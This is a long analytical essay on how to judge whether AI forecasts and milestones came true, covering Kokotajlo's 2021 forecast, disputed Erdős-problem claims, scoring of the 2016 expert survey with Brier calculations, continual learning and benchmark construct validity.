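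Today's frameworks fit the definition. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a framework in which a model can delegate work to subagents, store memories and keep a to-do list. The dates are about right too, since Kokotajlo expected the first bureaucracies in 2022 and expected them to be the centre of attention in 2025. It is less clear how much credit he deserves for the 2022 date, because when Collier asked him whether people were already working on such things in 2021, he couldn't remember.

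The consequence Kokotajlo imagined is more doubtful. In his story, by 2025 experts would be inventing cleverer and cleverer bureaucracies, and making models bigger would no longer be "cool". Adamczewski and Bloom report that on an earlier set of open conjectures, the elaborate framework was no more accurate than a basic agent with minimal tools. This result covers one kind of task, and they kept the framework because future models may use it better. But the result suggests that, at least in mathematics, clever design has mattered less than the story implied.

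### Agents arrived by a different route

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had predicted good AI agents for 2025, able to browse the internet, use a computer, run for long periods and chat. The essay's 2025 chapter doesn't quite contain that prediction. Assistants that navigate the internet are a dream in the 2022 chapter, and they "finally work" for serious economic tasks in 2026. If capable agents arrived in 2025, as he now says, the essay's date was about a year too late. He also calls 2026 "the year of the AI assistant", which would make the date exactly right. Either way, the forecast was close for one made in 2021.

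He was wrong about how agents would develop. In the essay, the breakthrough of 2025 is a system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Developers build a large pretrained model into a bigger system, then train the whole system by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). They then train larger models on more games, and the same technology produces the assistants of 2026.

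Instead, companies built training environments from mathematics problems, coding problems and web research. Kokotajlo now calls his version "totally wrong", although the broader idea of combining language models with reinforcement learning held up. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but hadn't considered that processing game images is very expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

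The essay's forecast was right about the function and approximate date but wrong about the mechanism, so the verdict has to be split. Recording it as "mostly right" would hide a practical difference. A company that used the essay to plan for office assistants in 2026 would have done well, but anyone who watched progress in games for an early warning would have been misled.

### What Cicero did and did not show

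In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a system that plays Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in writing. DeepMind's 2020 system had played only a version of the game without conversation. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dates the first AI victory over humans at Diplomacy to late 2022, about three years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story.

Cicero showed that an AI system could combine conversation with strategy well enough to compete with people. Kokotajlo's essay required play "as well as human experts", so whether Cicero met his milestone depends on how strong its opponents were and what they had been told. Kokotajlo recalled to Collier that Cicero matched humans only while they didn't know they were facing an AI. He also remembers its developers believing that players who knew could talk it into giving up its resources.

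In the essay, a million gamers go to a website to talk with the AI, so they presumably know they are playing against one. If Kokotajlo's memory is right, Cicero did the task under easier conditions than he had described. But the essay doesn't mention informed opponents, so a judge who follows only its wording could mark the milestone as met in 2022.

Cicero's success at Diplomacy did not show that general-purpose agents were near. In Kokotajlo's essay, the game mattered because the same technology would soon run useful assistants. He later commented under the essay that Diplomacy had come sooner than expected but in a "less generalizeable" way. Someone who thought Cicero was that technology would have expected working assistants in 2023, two or three years too soon.

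### Can a loose enough reading make any forecast come true?

Sceptics can object that this kind of search will always find something. With thousands of AI products to choose from and a long list of synonyms, a patient reader could match almost any old prediction to a product, much as readers have matched prophecies to events for centuries.

The essay's forecast of AI propaganda has attracted such readings. Kokotajlo imagined political campaigns using models trained on measured changes in people's opinions, and an internet split by 2026 into territories, with conservative Christians running their own email, social network and payment system. A reader who commented on Collier's interview argued that this had come true "at the substrate layer", citing flattering chatbots and recommendation algorithms. Kokotajlo joked in 2025 that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's founding of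 Truth Social might mean things were on track. In the interview he rejected that match, partly because Twitter still has many left-wing users.

The best protection is to settle on a description, in the forecast's own words, before looking for candidates. It also helps to check whether the description was already true when the forecaster was writing. "AI influences what people believe online" was already true of recommendation algorithms in 2021, so finding an example in 2026 doesn't show foresight. "Campaigns train language models on measured changes in opinion" is narrow enough that a search could find no examples.

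A reviewer also has to count the misses. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer listed every statement in the forecast's chapters for 2022 to 2024 that he could reasonably treat as a prediction, then graded each one.

| Spicer's grade | Chapter on 2022 | Chapter on 2023 | Chapter on 2024 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
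| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column is calculated from Spicer's yearly figures. His printed totals for the ambiguous and wrong predictions are 8 and 6, each too low by one. A little over half of the predictions were right, and 2024 had the largest share of failures.

This is a good record, but the grading was rough, since Spicer spent about an hour on it and mostly followed his intuition. One of the predictions, "In 2022, the hype is building", would be hard to get wrong. To allow for this, he also scored difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and every prediction he marked as wrong scored at least 3. He had the impression that the technical claims did better than the ones about society.

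He also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract the predictions from the text. It missed the passage about notes to self, even though it reasons by writing such notes. A reviewer working from its list would not have tested the essay's most striking match.

The forecast about chip factories is among the clearest misses. Kokotajlo wrote that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built "lots of new fabs". Spicer counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed capable of making chips relevant to AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Collier adds that the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory. Kokotajlo also predicted a "new chip shortage" in 2026. A reviewer who read only the 2026 chapter might count that as a success, even though the old shortage had never ended.

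On propaganda, Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this", but he isn't certain. People who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he predicted. A fair summary is that no one has shown propaganda on the scale he described. Alexander lists it as a miss right after writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right". He also lists the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 rather than in 2024.

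### "Open" problems that already had solutions

People searching in another field can misread its vocabulary. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades.

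Bloom, whose website supplied the list, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved the problems. According to The Decoder, Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Removing the labels shows that Weil's version doesn't match what happened. He described the model as producing a new proof for a problem nobody had solved, but it had found a reference to somebody else's proof for a problem whose solution Bloom hadn't seen. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the researchers had given the model a link to a problem, or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" status.

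Some critics then made the opposite mistake. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. The published prompts don't support this, because the task was to find references. The result was a false match for "AI solves open problems" but good evidence for a different milestone, finding an earlier result when the searcher doesn't know its name or field. This ability is useful to mathematicians and to anyone following the procedure in this section.

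The confusion goes well beyond one announcement. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI and human experts screened 700 conjectures marked "Open" in the database and addressed 13 of them. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. The 13 mix proofs with literature searches, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 conjectures were open, so 13 in 700 should not be read as a success rate.

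Even experts compiling lists of open problems can miss published answers. *OpenFrontiers*, a collection published in October 2026, dropped one problem on review because its answer was already in print. A wiki that records AI work on Erdős problems has a separate category for solutions where someone later found comparable literature, and *From Solvers to Research* counts 24 problems in it. Because such literature can turn up later, a judge should date any verdict that a solution is new.

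### A list of problems chosen in advance

A reviewer who stopped looking after the false claim of October 2025 would have missed that it soon became true of later models. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He warned that many Erdős problems are easy and that hardly anyone had tried them. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem with a long history of partial results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this and two other AI solutions as "a watershed moment".

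It is still hard to judge from announcements how often AI succeeds, because companies usually report only the problems their models solve. Outsiders also rarely learn what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. To avoid this, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test with the problems fixed beforehand. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 unsolved problems on his site. All 68 were open in August 2026.

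Each model got one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The models worked without human guidance or internet access, but could consult an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

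The rules address what went wrong in 2025, because the checker accepts only a complete proof and a reference to an old paper would not count. But Lean can't check whether a statement captures the problem Erdős had in mind. SiliconANGLE (2026) raises the same point about ten results that OpenAI announced in August, which came with Lean proofs but had not been peer reviewed. For the Epoch test, Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch had translated into Lean with AI. Whether a problem counts as open still depends partly on what he and other mathematicians know, but most of these problems have received much attention for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely.

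The 3% result applies to one budget and one format. When others translated the solution of the unit distance conjecture into Lean, 18 pages of mathematics became 1.2 million lines of code. A model might find an argument but exhaust its budget before finishing the translation. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problem 548 in only one of three, so a model can easily fail a single attempt at something it is able to do.

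According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra's two solutions in the official run meet the milestone "an AI system solves an open Erdős problem", since a model found them alone and a machine checked them. A milestone such as "solves most of the important ones" remains unmet, and a judge can use the fixed list to track it.

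### The enzyme system

A disputed discovery in biology is harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

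Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" covers anything from proposing the whole idea to making minor fixes to someone else's. Which of these counts depends on the milestone's specification. If the milestone requires an AI system to identify a new enzyme system from public data, and the Copenhagen findings were among the inputs, Claude did a different task. If it lets a laboratory supply its results and requires an interpretation the laboratory didn't have, Claude might still qualify.

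Bloom could check the Erdős claims against published papers. If the Copenhagen findings were unpublished when the group shared them, a literature search would not have found them. A judge would then need the group's dated exchanges with Claude to see what the researchers had already concluded and what, if anything, Claude added. Until someone independent has made that comparison, the enzyme system should stay on the list of candidates but not count as a discovery by AI.

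## Judging whether a renamed or differently built system meets the terms

Once a search finds a candidate, the judge has to compare it with the wording of the milestone. Even people who know the field well can disagree at this step. Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed when they later judged the same milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

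### The survey and the word "feasible"

The survey covered 32 "narrow tasks", from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that 352 researchers responded. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that each respondent saw only four randomly chosen tasks. Some gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. On average, at most 44 people considered each task, and they were split between these two forms of the question.

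AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines a task as feasible if a lab with top resources could do it "in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. This definition keeps commercial interest out of the forecast, but it makes the outcome hard to judge because outsiders can't tell whether a lab could do something it hasn't tried.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) looked for public demonstrations that the survey's milestones had been met. He reasoned that any task a lab had done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, had been feasible a year earlier, so he compared the demonstrations with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He thought this was probably an undercount, since labs may not have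 disclosed some abilities or bothered to develop others.

One milestone in the survey was to "play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players". In Angry Birds, players knock down towers with a catapult. The experts' median answers gave the milestone a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within six. No system had done this, and Levermore's explanation was that no lab had seriously tried. A judge who required a demonstration would mark the milestone as unmet, but one who asked only whether a top lab could do it within a year might well say yes. The survey's definition supports the second judge, but that judge has much less evidence to go on.

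### Sorting lists and writing Python

One milestone required a system to learn an efficient way of sorting numbers that also worked on lists far longer than any it had trained on. It had to do this "without being given the form of the solution". Levermore marked the milestone as met, citing a sorting algorithm that uses machine learning. In tests on up to a billion numbers, the algorithm was on average more than three times as fast as the standard C++ sorting routine.

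Stein-Perlman had thought the milestone had not been met. He eventually deferred to Levermore about this algorithm, but still felt strongly that language models shouldn't count. The milestone's wording supports him on this point. A language model can write a program that sorts a list of any length, but it learned to do so from text full of sorting programs, which gave it the form of the solution.

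The same clause leaves some doubt about whether the learned algorithm qualifies, because its speed doesn't show that the sorting method was learned. If engineers wrote the procedure and training only tuned one part of it, the engineers supplied the form of the solution, and a strict judge would mark the milestone as unmet.

The Python milestone was to "write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a common sorting method. Respondents were to suppose the system was "given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI's coding model Codex could write quicksort, but its training data included public code containing it.

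Stein-Perlman took "given only" to limit both the training data and what the system receives when someone asks for the code. Levermore thought it limited only what the system receives at that point. He argued that the survey would otherwise have used words like "trained only on". He pointed out that the StarCraft milestone has a system play "given a video of the screen", and nobody reads this as a ban on other training material.

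The rest of the survey contains support for both Levermore and Stein-Perlman. One task is to beat the best Go players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". This shows that a limit on training could be stated explicitly when one was intended, which favours Levermore. But another task is to translate speech from an unfamiliar language "given only unlimited films with subtitles" in it, and the survey adds that the system may have training data for other languages. This addition would be unnecessary if "given only" had nothing to do with training, which favours Stein-Perlman.

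The examples of quicksort also support Stein-Perlman's reading. A system that already knows quicksort doesn't need them, so the survey's designers were probably interested in whether a system could work out a procedure by watching it. The text is still ambiguous, so a judge should report a verdict for each reading.

### Transcription, translation and StarCraft

To meet the transcription milestone, an AI had to transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" and do it "as well as a typical human can". Alexander had planned to mark the milestone as unmet because AI was not close to the best human transcribers. Levermore replied, correctly, that the milestone required AI to match only a typical human. He proposed Whisper as a candidate, an OpenAI model that came close to professional transcribers in OpenAI's own tests.

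Even after deciding which people to compare a system with, a judge still has to check that it was tested under the conditions the milestone describes. Another reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording with several accents and thought it did slightly worse than a typical person would. One recording can't settle the question, but unlike an average over clear recordings, it tests what the milestone describes. The first table in Alexander's article lists transcription as achieved in 2022, but two later tables list it as not yet achieved.

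For translation, the system had to match someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" on most types of text and in most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. After a few quick tests, Alexander thought ChatGPT had done this, although his article later marked the milestone as unmet. Levermore also marked it as unmet. He had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did. He also noted that journalists at *Le Monde* edit the machine-assisted translations for its English edition, and that an organisation he knew still paid bilingual students to translate.

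None of this is strong evidence. People may overrate their own translations, and a national newspaper needs better translations than an untrained bilingual can produce. The students' jobs are evidence about adoption, which survey respondents were told to ignore. In a better test, judges would compare unlabelled translations by the model and by untrained bilinguals, across many languages and kinds of text.

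The milestone for StarCraft 2, a real-time strategy game, was to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time". Levermore first marked it as met because of DeepMind's AlphaStar, then changed his mind when Alexander pointed out that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. AlphaStar won two out of three games against Serral, one of the world's strongest players, but Serral was playing under heavy restrictions. The milestone also required the system to play from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar didn't do.

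DeepMind had limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, but the milestone contains no such limit. AlphaStar's defenders argued that a faster version would beat anyone, and that a lab could train another network to read the screen. Both claims are plausible, and the word "feasible" allows a judge to consider them. But DeepMind had not built such a system, so the most a judge could record in 2023 was "arguably feasible, not demonstrated".

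### School essays and explanations of games

The essay had to be one for a high-school history class that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Alexander was surprised that Levermore marked this as unmet, since it seemed an obvious use of ChatGPT. Levermore replied that if ChatGPT's essays were getting high marks, somebody would have publicised it.

The discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* contains some evidence on each side. A philosophy professor had called one paper "the best paper in the class" before the student admitted to using ChatGPT. But this was a university course, and nobody knew how much the student had contributed. A commenter then asked ChatGPT for a 1,200-word essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, one of the survey's examples, and sent the result, which was under 500 words, to a history teacher.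 The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for pupils aged 14 to 16, and might have given it a 6. She praised the structure but wanted more critical analysis.

That isn't a high grade, though one short essay from one prompt is weak evidence of the best ChatGPT could do. Levermore soon came to think that GPT-4 met the criteria, but he didn't change his verdict because he was scoring what was public in February 2023. Alexander dated the milestone to 2023, the experts' median year.

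The milestone about explaining games received less attention, but its verdict was shakier. For any computer game that a machine plays well, the system had to explain the machine's moves in a way that felt "concise and complete to a layman". Levermore changed the verdict to "met" after playing Scrabble with ChatGPT. He also asked ChatGPT to imagine watching another AI system play Montezuma's Revenge, and ChatGPT clearly summarized what that system was doing and why.

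However, ChatGPT had not seen any play, so it had no moves to explain. Its account may have seemed complete to a layman, and a lenient judge could accept it. But the milestone requires the reasons behind the machine's choices, and ChatGPT's account, though fluent, was invented. A fair test would use recorded games and check whether the explanations help people predict the machine's next moves.

### How much one verdict changes the score

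Levermore gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21. To calculate it, he needed a probability for each milestone at five and a half years, but the survey supplied only the years at which the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. He used the highest of these percentages that the experts' forecast had reached by then. For school essays, they gave 10% at two years and 50% at seven, so he used 10%. He also used 10% when their forecast hadn't yet reached 10%.

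This rule gives 24 milestones a probability of 10%, seven a probability of 50% and one, poker, a probability of 90%. Poker was met, as were six of the milestones at 10%. The seven at 50% add 0.25 each whatever happened. The calculation is therefore:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 = 0.2125

A milestone with probability p adds (1 − p)² to the total if the judge marks it as met and p² if not. Changing one verdict from "not met" to "met" therefore changes the total by:

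(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

Dividing by the number of milestones, N, gives the change in the Brier score:

(1 − 2p) / N

With 32 milestones, changing the verdict on one that was given a 10% probability raises the score by 0.8/32, or 0.025. At 50%, changing the verdict makes no difference. The StarCraft, sorting and Angry Birds milestones were all given 50%, so the arguments over whether they had been met, including whether AlphaStar had won at StarCraft, couldn't affect the score.

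After publication, Levermore changed StarCraft to "not met" and game explanations to "met". The number of milestones met stayed at 10, but his score rose from 0.19 (0.1875 before rounding) to 0.2125. The StarCraft change had no effect because its probability was 50%, which scores the same either way under the formula. The 10% probability for game explanations accounts for the whole increase.

The table shows what happens to the score under other sets of verdicts.

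| Verdicts | Milestones met | Total squared error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's | 10 | 6.80 | 0.21 |
| Levermore's, but refusing sorting, Python and transcription | 7 | 5.20 | 0.16 |
| Levermore's, but allowing translation, essays and StarCraft | 13 | 8.40 | 0.26 |
| Alexander's first table | 11 | 7.60 | 0.24 |
| Alexander's later tables | 9 | 6.00 | 0.19 |

The experts do clearly better than a constant 50% forecast (0.25) on the strict verdicts and slightly worse on the generous ones. Most of their probabilities were low, so nearly every additional success under the generous verdicts is one they had considered unlikely, which worsens their score.

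Part of this sensitivity comes from the rounding. A straight line between the experts' answers would give school essays a probability of 38% instead of 10%, and changing that verdict would then move the score by less than 0.01. Treating every milestone this way (with a line from zero for those that hadn't reached 10%) gives a score of 0.22 on Levermore's verdicts, 0.18 on the strict ones and 0.23 on the generous ones, so the experts beat the constant 50% forecast in all three cases. Levermore thought his rounding had unfairly penalised the experts. It made little difference to their score on his own verdicts, but it exaggerated how much the disputes matter.

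Levermore estimated that the experts expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met. Giving every milestone a 9-in-32 chance would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than the experts' 0.21. He also shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones, got 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts probably did know something about which tasks would come first, though less than his shuffle suggests.

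A disputed verdict can change forecasters' scores more than it changes the comparison between them. Before his revision, Levermore checked how the scores would change if ChatGPT's essays counted. The experts' score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, and a version of their forecasts with every date 1.5 times further away rose from 0.26 to 0.28. Both gave essays a probability of 10%, so the gap between them stayed the same. A version with every date 1.5 times closer gave essays 50%, and its score stayed at 0.27.

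### When the method matters

The disputes suggest that a judge should consider how a system did a task if the forecast's wording restricts the method. The judge should also consider this if the forecaster chose the milestone as a sign of some further ability, because a system may complete the task without having that ability. Otherwise, any method that works should count.

Poker is an easy case. The milestone was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat human players who included a champion of that event. Alexander reports that all three judges accepted this. Pluribus can't read an opponent's face, but the wording doesn't require it to. Likewise, a simple program built only for Angry Birds would be enough to meet that game's milestone. The Go milestone, however, limits the number of training games, so a system that needs a hundred million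 fails however well it plays.

Forecasters can write down what a milestone is meant to indicate and limit which methods count accordingly. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Newman proposes watching whether businesses let an AI system decide on refunds while talking to a customer. He wants the milestone to indicate whether language models can resist manipulation, such as a customer claiming to be a wizard who has cast a refund spell, so he requires a language model to read the customer's messages and make the decision itself. The statistical systems that card companies use to flag suspicious payments wouldn't count, however good their decisions, because customers can't manipulate them through conversation.

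A milestone's purpose is harder to judge when the forecaster left no explanation, because a judge who has to guess can easily choose a purpose that produces a convenient verdict. It is safer to record whether the system met the terms separately from whether it showed the ability the milestone was meant to test. A judge who thinks the Python milestone was about learning procedures from examples can record that Codex wrote the code and, separately, that this is no evidence it could have worked out quicksort by watching it. The first finding is the verdict under Levermore's reading, and the second limits what anyone should conclude from that verdict.

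### The AI effect

A judge who is allowed to object to a system's method can reject every success on that basis. People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect. *Toward Better AI Milestones* quotes Wikipedia's description of AI as "anything that has not been done yet", and Newman describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence and someone else writes a program that passes it. People can see how the program works, so they conclude that the test never required intelligence. Then they propose another test, amid complaints about moving goalposts.

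Chess went through this cycle. Computers play it by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, and many people decided that this wasn't really thinking. Newman partly agrees, since he thinks chess turned out to be a poor substitute for the general reasoning that people wanted to measure. But this only weakens the inference from chess to reasoning. A forecast that a computer would beat the world champion still came true, regardless of how the computer did it.

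One way to tell a fair objection from the AI effect is to check when the objection was first made. The survey already included the requirement that a StarCraft system play from a video of the screen in 2016, so it is fair to hold AlphaStar to it. A requirement added only after AlphaStar had played would suggest the AI effect.

It also helps to ask critics what failures they expect. Someone who says that a transcription model "only matches patterns" should be able to name recordings that the model will get wrong and a typical person will get right, as the reader who tried Whisper on a noisy recording did. An objection that doesn't lead a critic to expect any failure isn't a reason to change the verdict.

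### Where the disputed milestones stand in 2026

Language models have improved so much since Levermore's scoring that some of these disputes no longer matter. GPT-6 Astra wrote machine-checked proofs of open conjectures in Epoch AI's test, so it can certainly write quicksort. But the disputes about wording remain, because a better model doesn't change what "given only" meant in 2016.

In the table, "probably" marks an inference from this general improvement, not the result of a test on the survey's terms.

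| Milestone | Levermore's verdict, 2023 | Verdict in October 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting long lists | Met | Disputed; ordinary language models don't qualify | Finding out how much of the learned algorithm's procedure engineers supplied |
| Writing Python | Met | Met if "given only" covers just the request; otherwise open | A model trained without sorting programs |
| Transcription | Met | Probably met | A comparison with ordinary listeners on noisy recordings |
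| Translation | Not met | Probably met | An unlabelled comparison with untrained bilinguals |
| StarCraft | Not met | Probably feasible, but AlphaStar didn't show it | Matches against champions, played from a video of the screen |
| School essays | Not met | Probably met for grades | A decision on which detectors count |
| Angry Birds | Not met | Probably feasible | A serious attempt against the best players |

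The essay milestone refers to plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looked for copied text. Schools now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing, sometimes as part of the same product. An original essay by a language model could pass the older check and fail the newer one. A judge should apply the older check, because the milestone is about plagiarism, even if the newer software goes by the same name.

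The date also matters for a new scoring. For 15 of the 32 milestones, including transcription and Python, the experts' median answer was ten years, or mid-2026. If Levermore's one-year allowance still applies, labs have until mid-2027 to demonstrate these tasks. But a score calculated at ten years would give each of the 15 a probability of 50%, so each would add 0.25 to the total whether or not it was met. Counting how many of the 15 were met would be more informative, since about half should be if the experts were well calibrated.

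### Do notes and retraining amount to continual learning?

A current dispute about continual learning raises the same questions about method. AI companies train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then freeze them before release. Continual learning is, roughly, the ability to keep learning after that. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, today's language models can't do it, and many researchers see this as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. But Baseten (2026), an AI infrastructure company, considers continual learning for specialised tasks "essentially solved".

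Three publications use the term "continual learning" for different things. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it by its result, as "the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* also restricts the method, requiring the model to change its behaviour "without being retrained from scratch". Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes models that adjust their own weights as people use them.

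Companies can already get some of the benefits of this capability in three other ways. They can give a model a long context, meaning a large amount of text it can take into account at once. They can store notes from earlier conversations, which the application adds to the context when relevant, as Kumari explains in *AI amnesia*. Or they can collect new data and retrain the model.

*When Memories Get Good* estimates how long a model could keep adding notes before running out of room. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens (pieces of text) and each task takes up half of it, leaving 500,000 tokens for notes. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it can run for 50 days before that space is full. By then the company might have a better model ready to take over the notes. The essay calls this "prosaic continual learning" but says that real gains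 in intelligence come only with the next model.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives an argument for ignoring the method, which is that people learned to fly without building planes that flap their wings. It also gives reasons for doubt, including the limited size of contexts and the difficulty of retrieving the right information from them. The comparison with planes works if the milestone is about the result, but not if the terms require the weights to change.

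Suppose the milestone is that a bookkeeping assistant, given a correction on Monday, follows it on Thursday. A stored note is enough to meet this, and many current products could qualify. Retraining would be too slow unless the company updated the model within three days.

If the milestone is that a released model changes its own weights through use, notes and long contexts don't qualify because they don't change the weights. Ordinary retraining doesn't qualify either, because the company's engineers choose the data and start the training. Research from 2025 described in Mint comes closer. Language models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights, and one small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. A judge could say this ability has been demonstrated in a laboratory, but Mint's 2026 article treats its release in commercial models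 as still to come.

The hardest forecast to judge is one that uses continual learning as a sign of further ability. Suppose the forecaster wants to know whether the assistant could start at an unfamiliar firm and, after six months, handle new problems as well as an experienced clerk. Any method is allowed, but the assistant has to get better at handling cases that its notes don't cover, so a list of remembered corrections isn't enough.

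The central dispute is whether notes could ever achieve this. Some sceptics doubt that language models with very long contexts would invent new fields of science if they were left in a sealed box for the equivalent of a century with no human help. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, its author argues that a larger context wouldn't solve the problem. Supporters of notes can reply that hardly any job requires a century of isolated research, and that a new model will arrive long before a century has passed.

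Retraining also makes it unclear what counts as one system. If a company replaces its assistant with a new version every two months, the product keeps improving, but no single model does. Baseten argues that there is little practical difference between ten rounds of training on 100,000 examples each and one round on a million. This may be true for a fixed task with plenty of data. But a commenter under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* points out that retraining from scratch is increasingly expensive, and that repeated retraining can make a model lose what it knew before (catastrophic forgetting).

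Researchers disagree about how serious that problem is. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from experience, so they have a stake in the answer. Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes a way for language models to retain knowledge as they learn.

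A judge could test all these approaches to the bookkeeping assistant in the same way. The firm would set aside unfamiliar cases at the start, then give the assistant and a new clerk the same fresh batch each month, keeping the batches equally difficult. The terms would have to state whether the company may replace the model during the six months and whether its engineers may choose the training data. The assistant would meet the milestone if its results on unfamiliar cases kept pace with the clerk's under those terms, even if its weights never changed. It would not meet the milestone if it improved only on the kinds of cases where someone had already corrected it.

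## Reading a benchmark score as evidence that a milestone was reached

Few judges can run a six-month trial against a human clerk, so they usually have to rely on a test that someone has already run, most often a benchmark. Because a benchmark score is a number and other models have scores on the same test, it can look like firmer evidence than it is. The test may not measure what the milestone requires, and two scores with the same label may come from very different procedures.

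### Wishful names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs flattering names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

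Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the term and applied it to benchmarks, which researchers name "after the skills we hope they test". Her examples include Stanford's question-answering dataset, the RACE reading comprehension test and a benchmark of "general language understanding". By 2021 the best systems had outscored people on all three, although the people were typically paid online workers. News outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell objected that each test covered only a limited version of its skill, and that systems could succeed on many of them by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

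Language models have since become much better at reading, so her view that machines were far from human ability describes the systems of 2021. Her objection to the names still holds, because later progress doesn't make the 2021 scores good evidence that machines could read then.

A judge can borrow McDermott's trick by hiding a benchmark's name and describing the task. The Stanford test then becomes "given a short passage and a question, pick out the words that answer it". To fulfil a forecast that AI will read as well as people, a system would plainly have to do more than that.

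### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

Names like these raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability of interest, the task that stands in for it, the scoring rule, and the claim people make from the score. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

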